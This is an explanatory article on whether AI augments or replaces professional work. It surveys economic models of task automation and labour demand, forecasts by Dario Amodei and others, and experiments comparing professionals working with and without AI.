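# Does AI augment or replace professional work? The evidence and the competing framings

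## What it means for AI to augment or replace professional work

Professional work requires long training and judgement about particular cases. Doctors, lawyers, programmers, writers and consultants do it, as do many customer support staff, in a narrower field. For decades, software helped them mostly by storing and searching information and doing calculations. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also draft, summarise, translate and write code. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, economists, companies and the professions have argued over whether these systems augment professionals or replace them.

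People disagree partly because they use "replace" to mean different things. It can mean that AI takes over a task, that a person loses their job to AI, or that AI shrinks a whole occupation.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is one piece of work, a job is the bundle of tasks that one person does, and an occupation is all jobs of one type. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) illustrates the difference with radiologists, who look for abnormalities in a scan, check them against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, communicate the results and sign the report. Software that reads scans well does one of these tasks, which is partly why hospitals are short of radiologists ten years after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton advised against training any more. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, quoted in the article,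 add that the tasks in most jobs "must be performed together", so a firm cannot always automate one task separately.

Here, automation means that AI does a task and a person at most requests or checks it. Augmentation means that a worker remains involved and uses AI to produce more, better or different work. Because automation applies to tasks and augmentation to workers, the same software can do both. Displacement is a fall in demand for workers' labour, which shows up in hiring, hours, employment or pay.

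### Three questions in one

"Augment or replace" covers at least three questions: who does the task, what happens to the worker's output and skill, and what happens to demand for the worker.

A hypothetical law firm shows how much the answers can differ. A commercial lawyer handles forty supplier contracts a month. Two juniors do the first reads, which take five hours per contract, and the lawyer then spends two hours on each contract correcting their notes and advising the client. The firm buys an AI system that does the first read in minutes. A junior now needs half an hour per contract to check the system's references. The lawyer gets the notes sooner and with fewer errors, and needs one hour instead of two.

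The first read is automated under any reasonable definition. The lawyer is augmented, because she can now handle eighty contracts a month in the same eighty hours that forty used to take. The juniors used to spend 200 hours a month on first reads, and will spend only 40 on checking even if the firm doubles its business. The firm would need 400 contracts a month, ten times the original number, to keep them as busy on this task as before. Unless it finds them other work, it will hire fewer juniors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, describes the same split in real firms, where wider demand for legal services would be good for partners but bad for first-year associates, who would lose their document review.

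Economists would call the system a complement to the lawyer's labour and a substitute for the juniors'. AI complements labour if cheaper AI raises demand for that labour, and substitutes for it if cheaper AI lowers that demand. Economists use models of labour demand to work out when each happens, but the outcome also depends on what the firm chooses to do. It could keep its juniors and give them work that clients could not previously afford.

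The second question is harder to answer because AI can also affect what workers learn. The juniors may never learn to catch what the lawyer catches, since they no longer read contracts from end to end. Higher output doesn't show that a worker has learned anything, either. In *AI and jobs*, a review of theory and evidence, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found that in controlled experiments AI tends to help inexperienced and weaker performers most on simple tasks. They warned, however, that some of this may be "passive pasting", in which people hand in the AI's text unchanged. A study that measured only output would then record a large gain for the worker even though the AI had done the task.

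### The collaborator framing

A framing is a way of describing AI to people, for instance as a tool, a teammate or a replacement. The idea of the computer as a collaborator dates back to at least 1960, when the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the "routinizable" work in between.

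The proposal drew on a record Licklider kept in 1957 of the hours he gave to technical thinking. He spent about 85 percent of them getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs or instructing an assistant how to plot them. In one case, it took several hours of calculation to put some experimental results into comparable form, and then a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted that one man's record of his own time is weak evidence, but it explains why he divided the work as he did. If most of an expert's day is clerical, a machine can take over most of the day's tasks and leave the expert more capable.

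Licklider also described an arrangement that he did not count as symbiosis. Designers of some large computer systems had aimed at full automation and fallen short, and the remaining operators, who did whatever had proved infeasible to automate, were there "more to help than to be helped". The distinction still applies today. A professional who spends the day correcting an AI's drafts might be in symbiosis with it or might only be doing the work it can't do, and human involvement alone does not show which.

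The tradition takes the verb "augment" from Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute. His 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, looked for ways technology could give "direct aid to an individual" in understanding complex situations and solving problems. A published version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), defined augmentation as an increase in a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as they need to, and solve it. The definition counted both faster and better understanding as increases in capability, and it did not mention employment.

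Software companies have since turned the idea into a product name. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, launched a programming assistant called Copilot in 2021, and Microsoft later used the name across its office software. The name implies that a person is still in charge, so it reassures the buyer's staff as well as describing the product. Researchers have run experiments to test whether such descriptions change how people work with AI.

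### The replacement framing

The best-known recent forecast of replacement comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In a May 2025 interview reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. The forecast has not come true, but its window runs to May 2030.

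Amodei has since described AI's effect on work in different ways. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" in a January 2026 essay. In May 2026 he was more hopeful, saying that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people turn to the remaining 10 percent, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. The juniors in the invented firm are in the same position, with half an hour left of every five, so they all keep their hours only if the work grows tenfold. Amodei also cautioned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might therefore cause a "big disruption".

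Amodei returned to his warning in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), where he wrote of a "decent possibility" that AI "still causes significant enduring job loss". He suggested that this might be intrinsic to a technology that broadly replicates human cognition. The passage is much weaker than his 2025 forecast and gives no percentage or date. In the same essay, he wrote that Anthropic looks for ways to give people as active a role as possible in working with AI. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work*, published the same month, also allows for some displacement, "though we cannot say how much".

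In September 2026 Anthropic outlined how the US job market could change under three levels of AI disruption. Jassem (2026) reported these scenarios in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, under a headline that put the possible loss four years away. The scenarios are not Anthropic's predictions. Its head of economics, Peter McCrory, had written in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far, although hiring of young workers in the most affected roles had softened.

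Because Amodei heads an AI company, readers may fairly question how much weight to give his forecasts. He says he speaks out so that governments and firms have time to prepare. Lichtenberg, writing about the softer version of May 2026, suggested that either new evidence had changed Amodei's mind or gloomy forecasts had begun to hurt Anthropic. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) places Amodei among "the alarmed" with three people outside Anthropic: the economist Anton Korinek, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

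The argument of Tawil's alarmed group depends on three premises: AI will become able to do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions, employers will prefer it to people, and new jobs will not make up for the old ones. "The patient", who include the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu, dispute the timing. They expect AI to displace and complement workers gradually, over decades, because the technology is brittle and organisations change slowly. "The excited", among them the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, expect AI to create more work for people than it removes. The economist David Autor belongs with them only conditionally, because he considers large-scale job creation possible but not the most likely outcome.

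All of these groups can accept that people and AI can work well together. The collaborator framing is mostly about who does which task and how capable the person becomes, while forecasts such as Amodei's are about demand for the person's work. For example, a lawyer may have an excellent AI copilot even as the legal profession shrinks.

### How one turns into the other

Augmentation can also come before replacement. In 1960, Licklider conceded that machines alone would come to dominate thinking in the distant future, but he valued the partnership between people and machines in the interim, which he said might last 15 years, or "10 or 500". Amodei has described a similar sequence on a shorter timescale. According to *Anthropic CEO：AI会让你效率翻倍，但总会取代你的工作*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, he expects AI first to multiply the output of junior white-collar staff, then to take over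 their jobs as automation approaches 100 percent.

The management scholars Sebastian Raisch and Sebastian Krakowski gave the fullest account of this in their 2021 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Management: The Automation–Augmentation Paradox*. Managers had usually treated automation and augmentation as alternatives, and much advice to companies favoured augmentation. Raisch and Krakowski argued that a company cannot keep the two apart for long. When people work on a task with a machine, they work out how to do it well in a form the machine can use, and the machine may later do it alone. In the law firm, every correction the lawyer makes to the AI's notes could be used to improve the next version. Automation in turn creates work for people, who must supervise the system, handle related tasks and take over again when conditions change. Raisch and Krakowski warned that pursuing only one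 of the two sets off a self-reinforcing cycle that harms both the company and society.

Their argument is conceptual, and they do not predict how quickly a given task will move from shared work to automation. But it is a reason to note the date of every finding. A study that finds lawyers and AI working side by side in 2024 may have described a temporary arrangement.

### Exposure

Many headline figures about AI and jobs measure exposure, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or has been observed doing. Researchers typically take a list of an occupation's tasks, judge each one against what the technology can do, and add up the results. The totals depend heavily on the threshold they choose for counting a task as exposed. One well-known study, by a team from OpenAI, the Wharton School and the Centre for the Governance of AI, counted tasks that the 2023 model GPT-4 could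 speed up. Tawil reports its finding that GPT-4, with additional software, could speed up more than half the tasks of over 46 percent of workers. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give a figure of 5.5 percent, but it counts jobs with high exposure in high-income countries, so both figures can be right.

Neither number is a forecast of job losses. Speeding up a task can mean automating it or augmenting the person who does it. The invented lawyer and the two juniors have opposite prospects even though the same task is exposed. Exposure scores also measure only whether AI could feasibly do a task. They leave out cost, law, ethics and social acceptance, which determine whether and how soon anyone will use it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the measures consistently show higher exposure in high-wage occupations, which makes them relevant to professionals, but concluded that it remains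 unclear whether exposure is good or bad for workers.

Scores from 2023 are out of date, mainly because of agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps on their own to reach a goal a person has set. At the end of 2026, agents write most of the code at the leading AI companies and often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. In other professions, models can produce finished reports, analyses and legal documents. On 220 tasks from OpenAI's GDPval test, which covers 44 occupations, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as good as or better than a professional's 83 percent of the time.

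### What each kind of evidence can answer

This level of capability is relevant only to the first question, and only for tasks like those in the test. The other two questions need different methods.

| Kind of evidence | Who does the task? | Worker's output and skill? | Demand for the worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic theory | Assumes an answer | Assumes an answer | Gives the conditions for a rise or fall |
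| Experiments on set tasks | Compare person, AI and both together | Output, yes; skill only with a later test without AI | No |
| Workplace experiments and rollouts | In part | Yes, for that workplace and tool | Seldom, and only inside the firm |
| Records of use | Yes, for one company's product | No | No |
| Employment and pay records | No | No | Yes, if researchers can rule out other causes |
| Case studies | Yes, in detail | In part | Yes, for one occupation or company |
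| Surveys and interviews | As people report it | As people report it | Mostly expectations |
| Experiments on how AI is described | No | Effects of the description on effort, trust and results | No |

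## Economic theory: when automating tasks raises or lowers demand for people

The juniors in the invented law firm keep their hours only if the firm takes on ten times as many contracts. Economists have several models of when demand grows enough to keep people employed and what happens to their pay. None can forecast employment by itself, but together they show which facts a forecast needs.

### The task model

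Many economists who study automation use some version of the task model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in the late 2010s. In this model, a firm must complete many tasks to make anything, and it assigns each task to the worker or machine that can do it most cheaply. *Tasks at Work* (2026), a later statement of the model, uses the example of making a smartphone, which involves design, parts, assembly, quality control and marketing. Craft workers, low-skill workers or robots could do the assembly, and technology affects which of them the firm uses.

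A new technology can change demand for labour through three effects. In the displacement effect, machines take over tasks, which leaves workers with a smaller share of the value of what the firm makes. The productivity effect raises demand for labour because cheaper production lowers prices, customers buy more, and firms need more people for the tasks they haven't automated. In what Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect, innovation creates new tasks that people do better than machines. In his 2026 essay *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans considers this approach more informative than asking whether a whole occupation is safe.

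The total pay of an industry's workers equals the value the industry produces multiplied by labour's share of it. Suppose an industry produces $100 million of value and pays workers $60 million. If AI takes over some of their tasks and labour's share falls from 60 to 50 percent, the industry has to grow by 20 percent to keep total pay at $60 million. If new tasks for workers bring the share back up to 55 percent, growth of about 9 percent is enough.

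How much the industry grows depends on how much cheaper AI makes its product. An AI system that costs slightly less than the workers it replaces displaces as many of them as a very cheap system, but it hardly lowers the product's price. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so." Workers can therefore be worse off with a system that saves a little money than with one that saves a lot, provided the cheaper system still leaves some tasks for them.

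The reinstatement effect has been large in the past. About 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940, according to *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), an essay by the economist David Autor and the innovation researcher Neil Thompson. They caution that new work usually benefits different people from those who lost the old work. Few displaced factory workers became programmers, and in the Industrial Revolution five decades passed before working-class living standards began to rise. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that most models compare the economy before and after a change, leaving out the unemployment and retraining in between.

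### Price, demand and hours

A legal case can illustrate the productivity effect. Suppose a case takes 10 hours, and AI cuts the time for 6 hours of that work by 80 percent, to 1.2 hours. The other 4 hours stay the same, so the case now takes 5.2 hours. If labour is the firm's only cost and competition forces it to pass on the whole saving, the price falls to 52 percent of its old level.

The effect on total hours depends on how strongly clients respond to the lower price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by 1 percent. If *e* is the same at every price, the number of cases changes by a factor of 0.52^(−*e*). Each case needs 0.52 times as many hours as before, so total hours change by a factor of 0.52 × 0.52^(−*e*), or 0.52^(1−*e*). A firm that starts with 100 cases and 1,000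 hours of work would end up as follows:

| Elasticity (*e*) | Cases | Total hours | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 139 | 721 | × 0.72 |
| 1 | 192 | 1,000 | × 1 |
| 1.5 | 267 | 1,387 | × 1.39 |

The same software, used in the same way, cuts work by 28 percent in the first row and increases it by 39 percent in the last, though exposure scores would be the same in all three rows.

History has examples of both outcomes. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) recounts that jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers over far greater distances, and demand for flights grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. Farming's share of American workers, by contrast, fell from 40 percent in 1900 to under 2 percent today, because people spend a smaller part of their income on food as they grow richer.

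### Relaxing the assumptions

The example assumes that labour is the only cost. If labour instead makes up 60 percent of the price, and rent, insurance and other costs stay the same, the price falls to 71 percent of its old level rather than 52. The firm then gains fewer new clients, while each case still needs only 5.2 hours. The price also falls less if the firm faces little competition and keeps half of the saving as profit. In both versions, the firm needs fewer hours of work than before automation, even with an elasticity of 1.5.

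The total also combines the hours of different workers. Suppose juniors did the 6 hours that AI shortens, and a senior lawyer did the other 4. With an elasticity of 1.5, demand for the senior lawyer's time rises to 2.67 times its old level, while demand for the juniors' time falls by almost half.

| Version of the example | Change in hours if *e* = 1.5 | Elasticity needed to keep hours steady |
|---|---|---|
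| Original assumptions | × 1.39 | 1 |
| Labour is 60 percent of costs | × 0.87 | 1.93 |
| Firm passes on half of the saving | × 0.78 | 2.38 |
| Juniors' hours only, original assumptions | × 0.53 | 2.46 |

Elasticity can also change as prices fall. The first price cut may attract clients who used to go without a lawyer, but once a lawyer has checked all of a company's supplier contracts, a further cut brings in little work. Rising wages can also limit the growth in cases. If demand for senior lawyers grows faster than firms can train them, their pay rises, which pushes the price back up.

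These changes mostly make the outlook for workers worse than in the original example, but an improvement in quality can make it better. Gans notes that a better service may attract people who previously did without, even if the price hardly changes. This requires the lawyer to spend some of the 4.8 hours that AI saves on doing the rest of the case better.

### Bottlenecks

Models of that kind build on the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In his model, production takes many steps, and a failure at any one can ruin the whole product, so improving one step makes the others more valuable.

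*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to AI. A worker has *h* hours to divide among *n* tasks. The quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, *a*, and output is the product of these qualities. A worker who splits the time evenly produces (*ah*/*n*)^*n*. If machines take over *k* of the tasks and do each with quality *θ*, the worker can divide the same hours among the rest, and output becomes *θ*^*k* × (*ah*/(*n*−*k*))^(*n*−*k*).

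Suppose a person splits 10 hours evenly between a job's two tasks, and each hour adds one point of quality. Each task then has a quality of 5, and output, the product of the two, is 25. If AI does one task equally well, the person can spend all 10 hours on the other, and output rises to 50. Output rises even if the AI is worse than the person at the task it takes over, as long as its quality is above 2.5. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. It is one reason Amodei might be right that the last 10 percent of a job expands to fill the day.

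In this model, automating a whole task augments the worker and often raises their pay. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other, because the indices add up tasks as if they were independent.

With ten tasks, six of them automated at the worker's original quality, the model's formula makes output 39 times larger. The model assumes that quality rises in proportion to time, without limit, which is true of few professional tasks. A lawyer who spends ten hours instead of four on a simple letter will not write one that is two and a half times better. When the remaining tasks suffer from a lack of attention, the model is more useful for predicting the direction of change than its size.

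Higher output per worker also doesn't guarantee more workers. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas combines the O-ring model with the elasticity of demand to show that letting workers focus on their remaining tasks can raise wages while employment falls, if customers don't want much more of the product. Imas adds that the number of tasks in a job matters. A firm that spends $10 million to automate one task still needs the worker if 19 others remain, but saves the whole salary if that task was the last one. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mainly driving, than about management consultants, who have higher exposure scores but seven or eight distinct tasks.

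The same reasoning implies that change may come suddenly. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may adopt automation in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reaches a similar result for a different reason. Doing one task can make a person better at related ones, so workers may keep doing some automatable tasks for the practice. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks then adds little or nothing to output, and automating the rest adds much more. A reader commenting on Imas's article suggested that white-collar workers may become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

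### Whether a task can leave the job

The focus mechanism depends on one person keeping all the remaining tasks, but a firm could split the job up instead. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, in which AI can either help a person with one task or do it alone, leaving a person to do the other. The outcome depends on the cost of separating the tasks. In a weak bundle, this cost is low, so the AI takes over its task and the job becomes narrower. Employment or earnings can then fall if demand for the product is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, the person still does the whole job, with better tools, and keeps a larger share of the revenue.

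Autor and Thompson give a small example of a strong bundle in an earlier paper. Most professionals file their own travel expenses, although the work needs none of their expertise, because only the traveller knows the reason for each expense. Garicano lists three larger reasons for keeping tasks together in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*:

- **Unpredictable demand.** A routine call to customer service may turn out to involve a delicate problem. A manager at a Chinese customer service firm told Wu that switching between AI and human agents would cost too much in coordination.
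- **Spillovers between tasks.** A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better.
- **Joint responsibility.** If AI drafts a document, a person signs it and something goes wrong, it is hard to separate their contributions, and clients and regulators want someone to hold accountable.

Online booking split up the travel agent's bundle of tasks by taking over flight searches and ticketing. Employment in the occupation is now more than 60 percent below its dot-com-era peak. The agents who stayed moved towards planning complicated trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. A study of only the remaining agents would find skilled people whom technology had helped, but it would miss most of the people who used to do the job.

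Garicano uses this theory to reject Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs, arguing that it confuses automating tasks with abolishing jobs. But the theory supports only the claim that a strong bundle keeps a person in each job. If that person now handles twice as many cases, the number of jobs still depends on demand. AI may also weaken the bundle. In a talk on *Messy Jobs*, his 2026 book with Li and Wu, Garicano called unbundling the real threat to workers. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) summarises his argument that, if coordination becomes easier, AI will do more of the tasks and leave people with "shells of jobs" that many others could fill.

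*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes one way this could happen. Firms often combine tasks in one job so that an expensive specialist doesn't have to wait for someone else to hand over the work. If AI does several consecutive steps and the worker checks only the last one, the worker needs less skill and costs less per hour. Waiting then costs the firm less, so it has less reason to keep the tasks together.

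Firms can also redraw jobs so that one worker gains from another's loss. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans shows that protecting a bundle of tasks can preserve the top job while eliminating the job of the less expert worker who used to do the automated task. In the invented law firm, the lawyer could take over the half hour of checking, and the juniors' role could disappear.

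### Which expertise remains

The models so far have mostly treated hours of work as interchangeable. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) starts from the fact that some tasks in a job need far more training than others. In its model, experts can do simple tasks but beginners can't do expert ones. Everyone in an occupation must be able to do all its remaining tasks, so only people who can do the hardest of them can enter.

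If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the people left in the occupation spend their time on the hard ones. Their skill becomes more valuable and fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. If a machine takes over the hardest tasks, more people can do what is left, so employment rises and pay falls. In both cases pay and employment, measured relative to the economy as a whole, move in opposite directions, whereas a simple fall in demand would push both down.

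Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two clerical occupations that computers transformed. Bookkeeping software took over basic record-keeping from accounting clerks and left them the problems that needed judgement. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose by 39 percent. Computers also took over the pricing and record-keeping that had required training from stock and inventory clerks, and left them counting and stocking. Over the same period, the number of these clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell by 13 percent.

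To test the idea across 303 occupations, the two researchers compared official descriptions of each occupation's tasks in 1977 and 2018. They measured the expertise in each task by its vocabulary, treating rare words from a recognisable field as signs of specialised knowledge. When an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent. As the model predicts, occupations tended to lose workers when their requirements rose and gain workers when their requirements fell.

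This is unusually good support for a theory of automation, although it has gaps. The model assumes an elasticity of demand above 1, so it rules out the possibility that accounting clerks lost jobs because firms had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this as a plausible alternative. Online shopping also increased demand for warehouse staff, which may account for some of the growth in inventory clerk jobs, though higher demand alone would have raised their pay. The data end in 2018, before large language models could do any of this work.

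Under this theory, AI affects people in the same occupation differently. Routine code is an easy task for senior software engineers, and automating it leaves them more time for design, but writing working code was the expert part of a junior engineer's job. Autor and Thompson expect AI to lower entry-level wages and possibly increase employment, as people who know what they want to build enter the field without deep technical skills. Researchers can test this prediction with payroll records, and a fall in junior hiring would be evidence against the possible increase in employment.

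Even two people with the same job title and seniority can fare differently. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models workers who each have their own mix of skills, and finds that changing a job's tasks has large and uneven effects on earnings. For example, a lawyer who is very good at drafting but bad with clients has more to lose from an AI that drafts than a colleague with the opposite strengths.

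### The Turing Trap and the case for complementary AI

If so much depends on which tasks AI takes over, developers could aim for the ones that help workers. Brynjolfsson made the best-known argument for doing so shortly before ChatGPT appeared. He argued that people who are indispensable to production can insist on a share of what they produce and have a voice in politics, but lose their bargaining power and political influence if machines can imitate them. A government could still redistribute the gains, but the recipients would depend on the goodwill of those who control the technology and would have little power to object if the payments stopped. Brynjolfsson called this the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human.

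He also argued that imitation creates less value than augmentation. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of free pottery and cart repairs, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services.

Brynjolfsson believed that the market would nevertheless favour imitation. Engineers like it because an existing human skill proves the goal is achievable. Executives like it because they can swap a machine into an existing process, and because labour is the largest cost in most company budgets. Neither group bears all the harm from lost work, some of which falls on families and communities. Firms may also automate too much where wages exceed what workers could earn elsewhere, for instance because of licensing rules or union bargaining. The firm saves the whole wage, but the excess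 over what the worker could earn elsewhere only moves from the worker to the firm.

Acemoglu, Autor and the economist Simon Johnson have also argued for steering AI towards complementing workers. According to *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025), a common policy lesson from Acemoglu, Johnson and Brynjolfsson is that society can shape the path of AI. Governments could, for example, use tax breaks and research funding to encourage tools that help teachers personalise lessons instead of tools that replace teachers.

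Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, replied that technologies cannot be divided into those that automate and those that augment, because the same technology can automate one person's work and augment another's. An AI system that automates a scarce skill may open a well-paid occupation to many people who lacked only that skill. They concluded that the effects on inequality depend more on whose tasks AI automates than on whether it automates any. They also gave examples of technologies that augmented people and still increased inequality. They advised researchers and policymakers to look at a system's outcomes instead of whether it imitates people.

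Medical diagnosis is an example that supports the reply. If AI could diagnose complex conditions, Autor and Thompson's model predicts that doctors' pay might fall as they lost their near-monopoly. If regulators allowed it, nurse practitioners could take on work they are now barred from doing, and earn more. Patients in rural areas would have better access to care. A government that funded only AI that left doctors' tasks alone would have prevented these changes.

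The reply is strongest against the policy of sorting technologies by design. In the hypothetical law firm, the same product augments the lawyer and automates the juniors' reading, so a tax official could classify it either way. The reply does less to answer Brynjolfsson's worry about bargaining power. Nurse practitioners gain from diagnostic AI because patients still need a person to do the rest of the work. If AI could do that work too, it would have nobody left to augment, and Brynjolfsson's warning would apply to both doctors and nurses.

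### When every model predicts displacement

Under all of these models, employers stop hiring people for a job if AI can do every task in it at lower cost, including any checking and any new tasks that arise, and customers and the law accept the result. Elastic demand doesn't prevent this, because AI also does the work that extra customers bring. The focus mechanism fails because workers have no remaining tasks to focus on, and AI can take over all the tasks in a strong bundle together.

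In the legal example, total hours of human work can grow and then decline before that point. Suppose the elasticity is 1.5 and the AI costs as much per case as half an hour of labour, however much of the work it does. With 5.2 hours of human work left in each case, total hours are 21 percent higher than before AI. They peak at 72 percent above the original level when one hour is left. After that, the AI's cost keeps the price from falling much further, so new clients no longer make up for the shrinking work per case. With six minutes left per case, total hours are 32 percent below the original level, and with none left they are zero. If the elasticity is 1 or less, total hours fall from the beginning.

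*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, finds a similar curve for the whole economy. As the share of automated tasks rises, almost all the benefit goes to workers at first. Total pay then peaks and declines, even though output keeps growing and owners of capital earn more. Rising wages are therefore poor evidence that AI will remain a complement, because in the model wages also rise before they decline.

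Models disagree about what happens to workers as the economy nears full automation. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income collapses if the tasks that only people can do disappear faster than AI and other improvements raise the value of the people still doing them. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, find that even where full automation eventually arrives, the last tasks are automated slowly, and economic growth is explosive but wages stagnate in the long run.

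The conditions for displacement may never hold. Some customers may pay for work because a human did it. Garicano describes experiments by Imas and Graelin Mandel in which the premium people paid for owning something exclusive fell by half when a machine had made it. He also expects managers to keep work that depends on authority, since a firm can dismiss a manager and a court can hold one liable, while no comparable institutions exist for AI. But laws can change, and a preference for human work in therapy or live music may not extend to contract review.

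Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will have jobs much like today's, but less sure about 2040 and 2050. They point to chess and Go, where teams of humans and machines briefly beat both humans and machines playing alone, until the machines improved so much that human partners no longer helped. They suspect the same may now be happening in customer service.

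## Experiments on set tasks: the professional, the AI, and the two together

Human partners stopped helping in chess once the machines were good enough alone. Researchers can test whether a professional task has reached that point by comparing three groups, or arms: professionals working alone, professionals working with AI, and AI working alone. They assign people to the first two arms at random so that differences in skill average out, and graders score the results without knowing who or what produced them.

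Most experiments compare professionals working alone with professionals using AI, but don't test the AI alone. Suppose lawyers score 60 out of 100 on a contract review by themselves and 80 with AI. If the AI scores 65 alone, this is augmentation, because neither could have reached 80 without the other. If the AI scores 80 alone, the lawyers may have added nothing, and if it scores 90, they made its work worse. An experiment that doesn't test the AI alone would show the same gain from 60 to 80 in all three cases.

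### Professionals with and without AI

In the first well-known experiment of this kind, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Only half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on the model GPT-3.5. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 percent, and graders rated the texts 18 percent higher in quality. The weaker writers gained most, so the gap between participants narrowed.

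At that speed, a participant could write two-thirds more texts per hour. But Noy and Zhang concluded that ChatGPT mostly substituted for effort and did little to complement skill. About two-thirds of the people who used it said they submitted its first output unedited. This "passive pasting" is closer to automating the task than to augmenting the writer. The experiment also did not establish who would benefit from the time saved. Zhang told MIT News that the right policy would depend on whether AI raised the wages of lower-paid workers or of people who already earned a lot.

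Later in 2023, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested how GPT-4 affected the work of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The "frontier" is the boundary between tasks AI does well and those it does badly. They call it jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on different sides. One group was given 18 small tasks involved in developing ideas for a new shoe, which GPT-4 did well. Consultants who used GPT-4 completed 12 percent more tasks than those who didn't, worked 25 percent faster and produced results that graders rated about 40 percent higher. Consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43 percent, and those above average by 17 percent.

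The other group had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers had designed this case so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. About 84 percent of the consultants working without AI reached the right answer, compared with only 60 to 70 percent of those using it. Among the AI users, those who had received some training in how to use it did worse. Graders nevertheless rated the AI users' written recommendations more highly, so the AI made wrong advice more persuasive. The consultants had no reliable sign that the task was beyond GPT-4. Newer models have long since passed the limits of 2023, but people could fail in the same way on tasks that are beyond today's models.

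*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), also led by Dell'Acqua, asked whether AI can stand in for a colleague. In 2024, 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems for a day. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist, and half of each kind had an assistant based on GPT-4. The researchers compared everyone with people who worked alone without AI:

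| Who did the work | Quality gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Without AI, technical staff proposed technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but people in both specialisms who used AI proposed a more even mix.

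Adding a second person to someone who already had AI raised average quality by almost nothing, so a company that cared only about the average could replace each pair with one person using AI. The second person did seem to matter for the best ideas. Pairs with AI were about 9 percentage points more likely than people working alone without AI to produce a proposal in the top tenth. The experiment didn't test AI alone, so it can't show whether the company needed the first person.

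How people use AI can matter as much as whether they have it. In *Large Language Model in Creative Work* (2024), Chen and Chan asked experts and non-experts to write advertisements, then ran the advertisements on social media and counted the clicks. Some participants used a language model as a ghostwriter, which wrote the text for them to revise. Others wrote their own text and used the model as a sounding board that gave feedback. The sounding board improved the non-experts' advertisements and brought them closer to the experts' work. The ghostwriter didn't significantly help either group and made the experts' advertisements worse. Chen and Chan attributed the harm to anchoring, meaning that people who began with the model's draft stayed too close to it.

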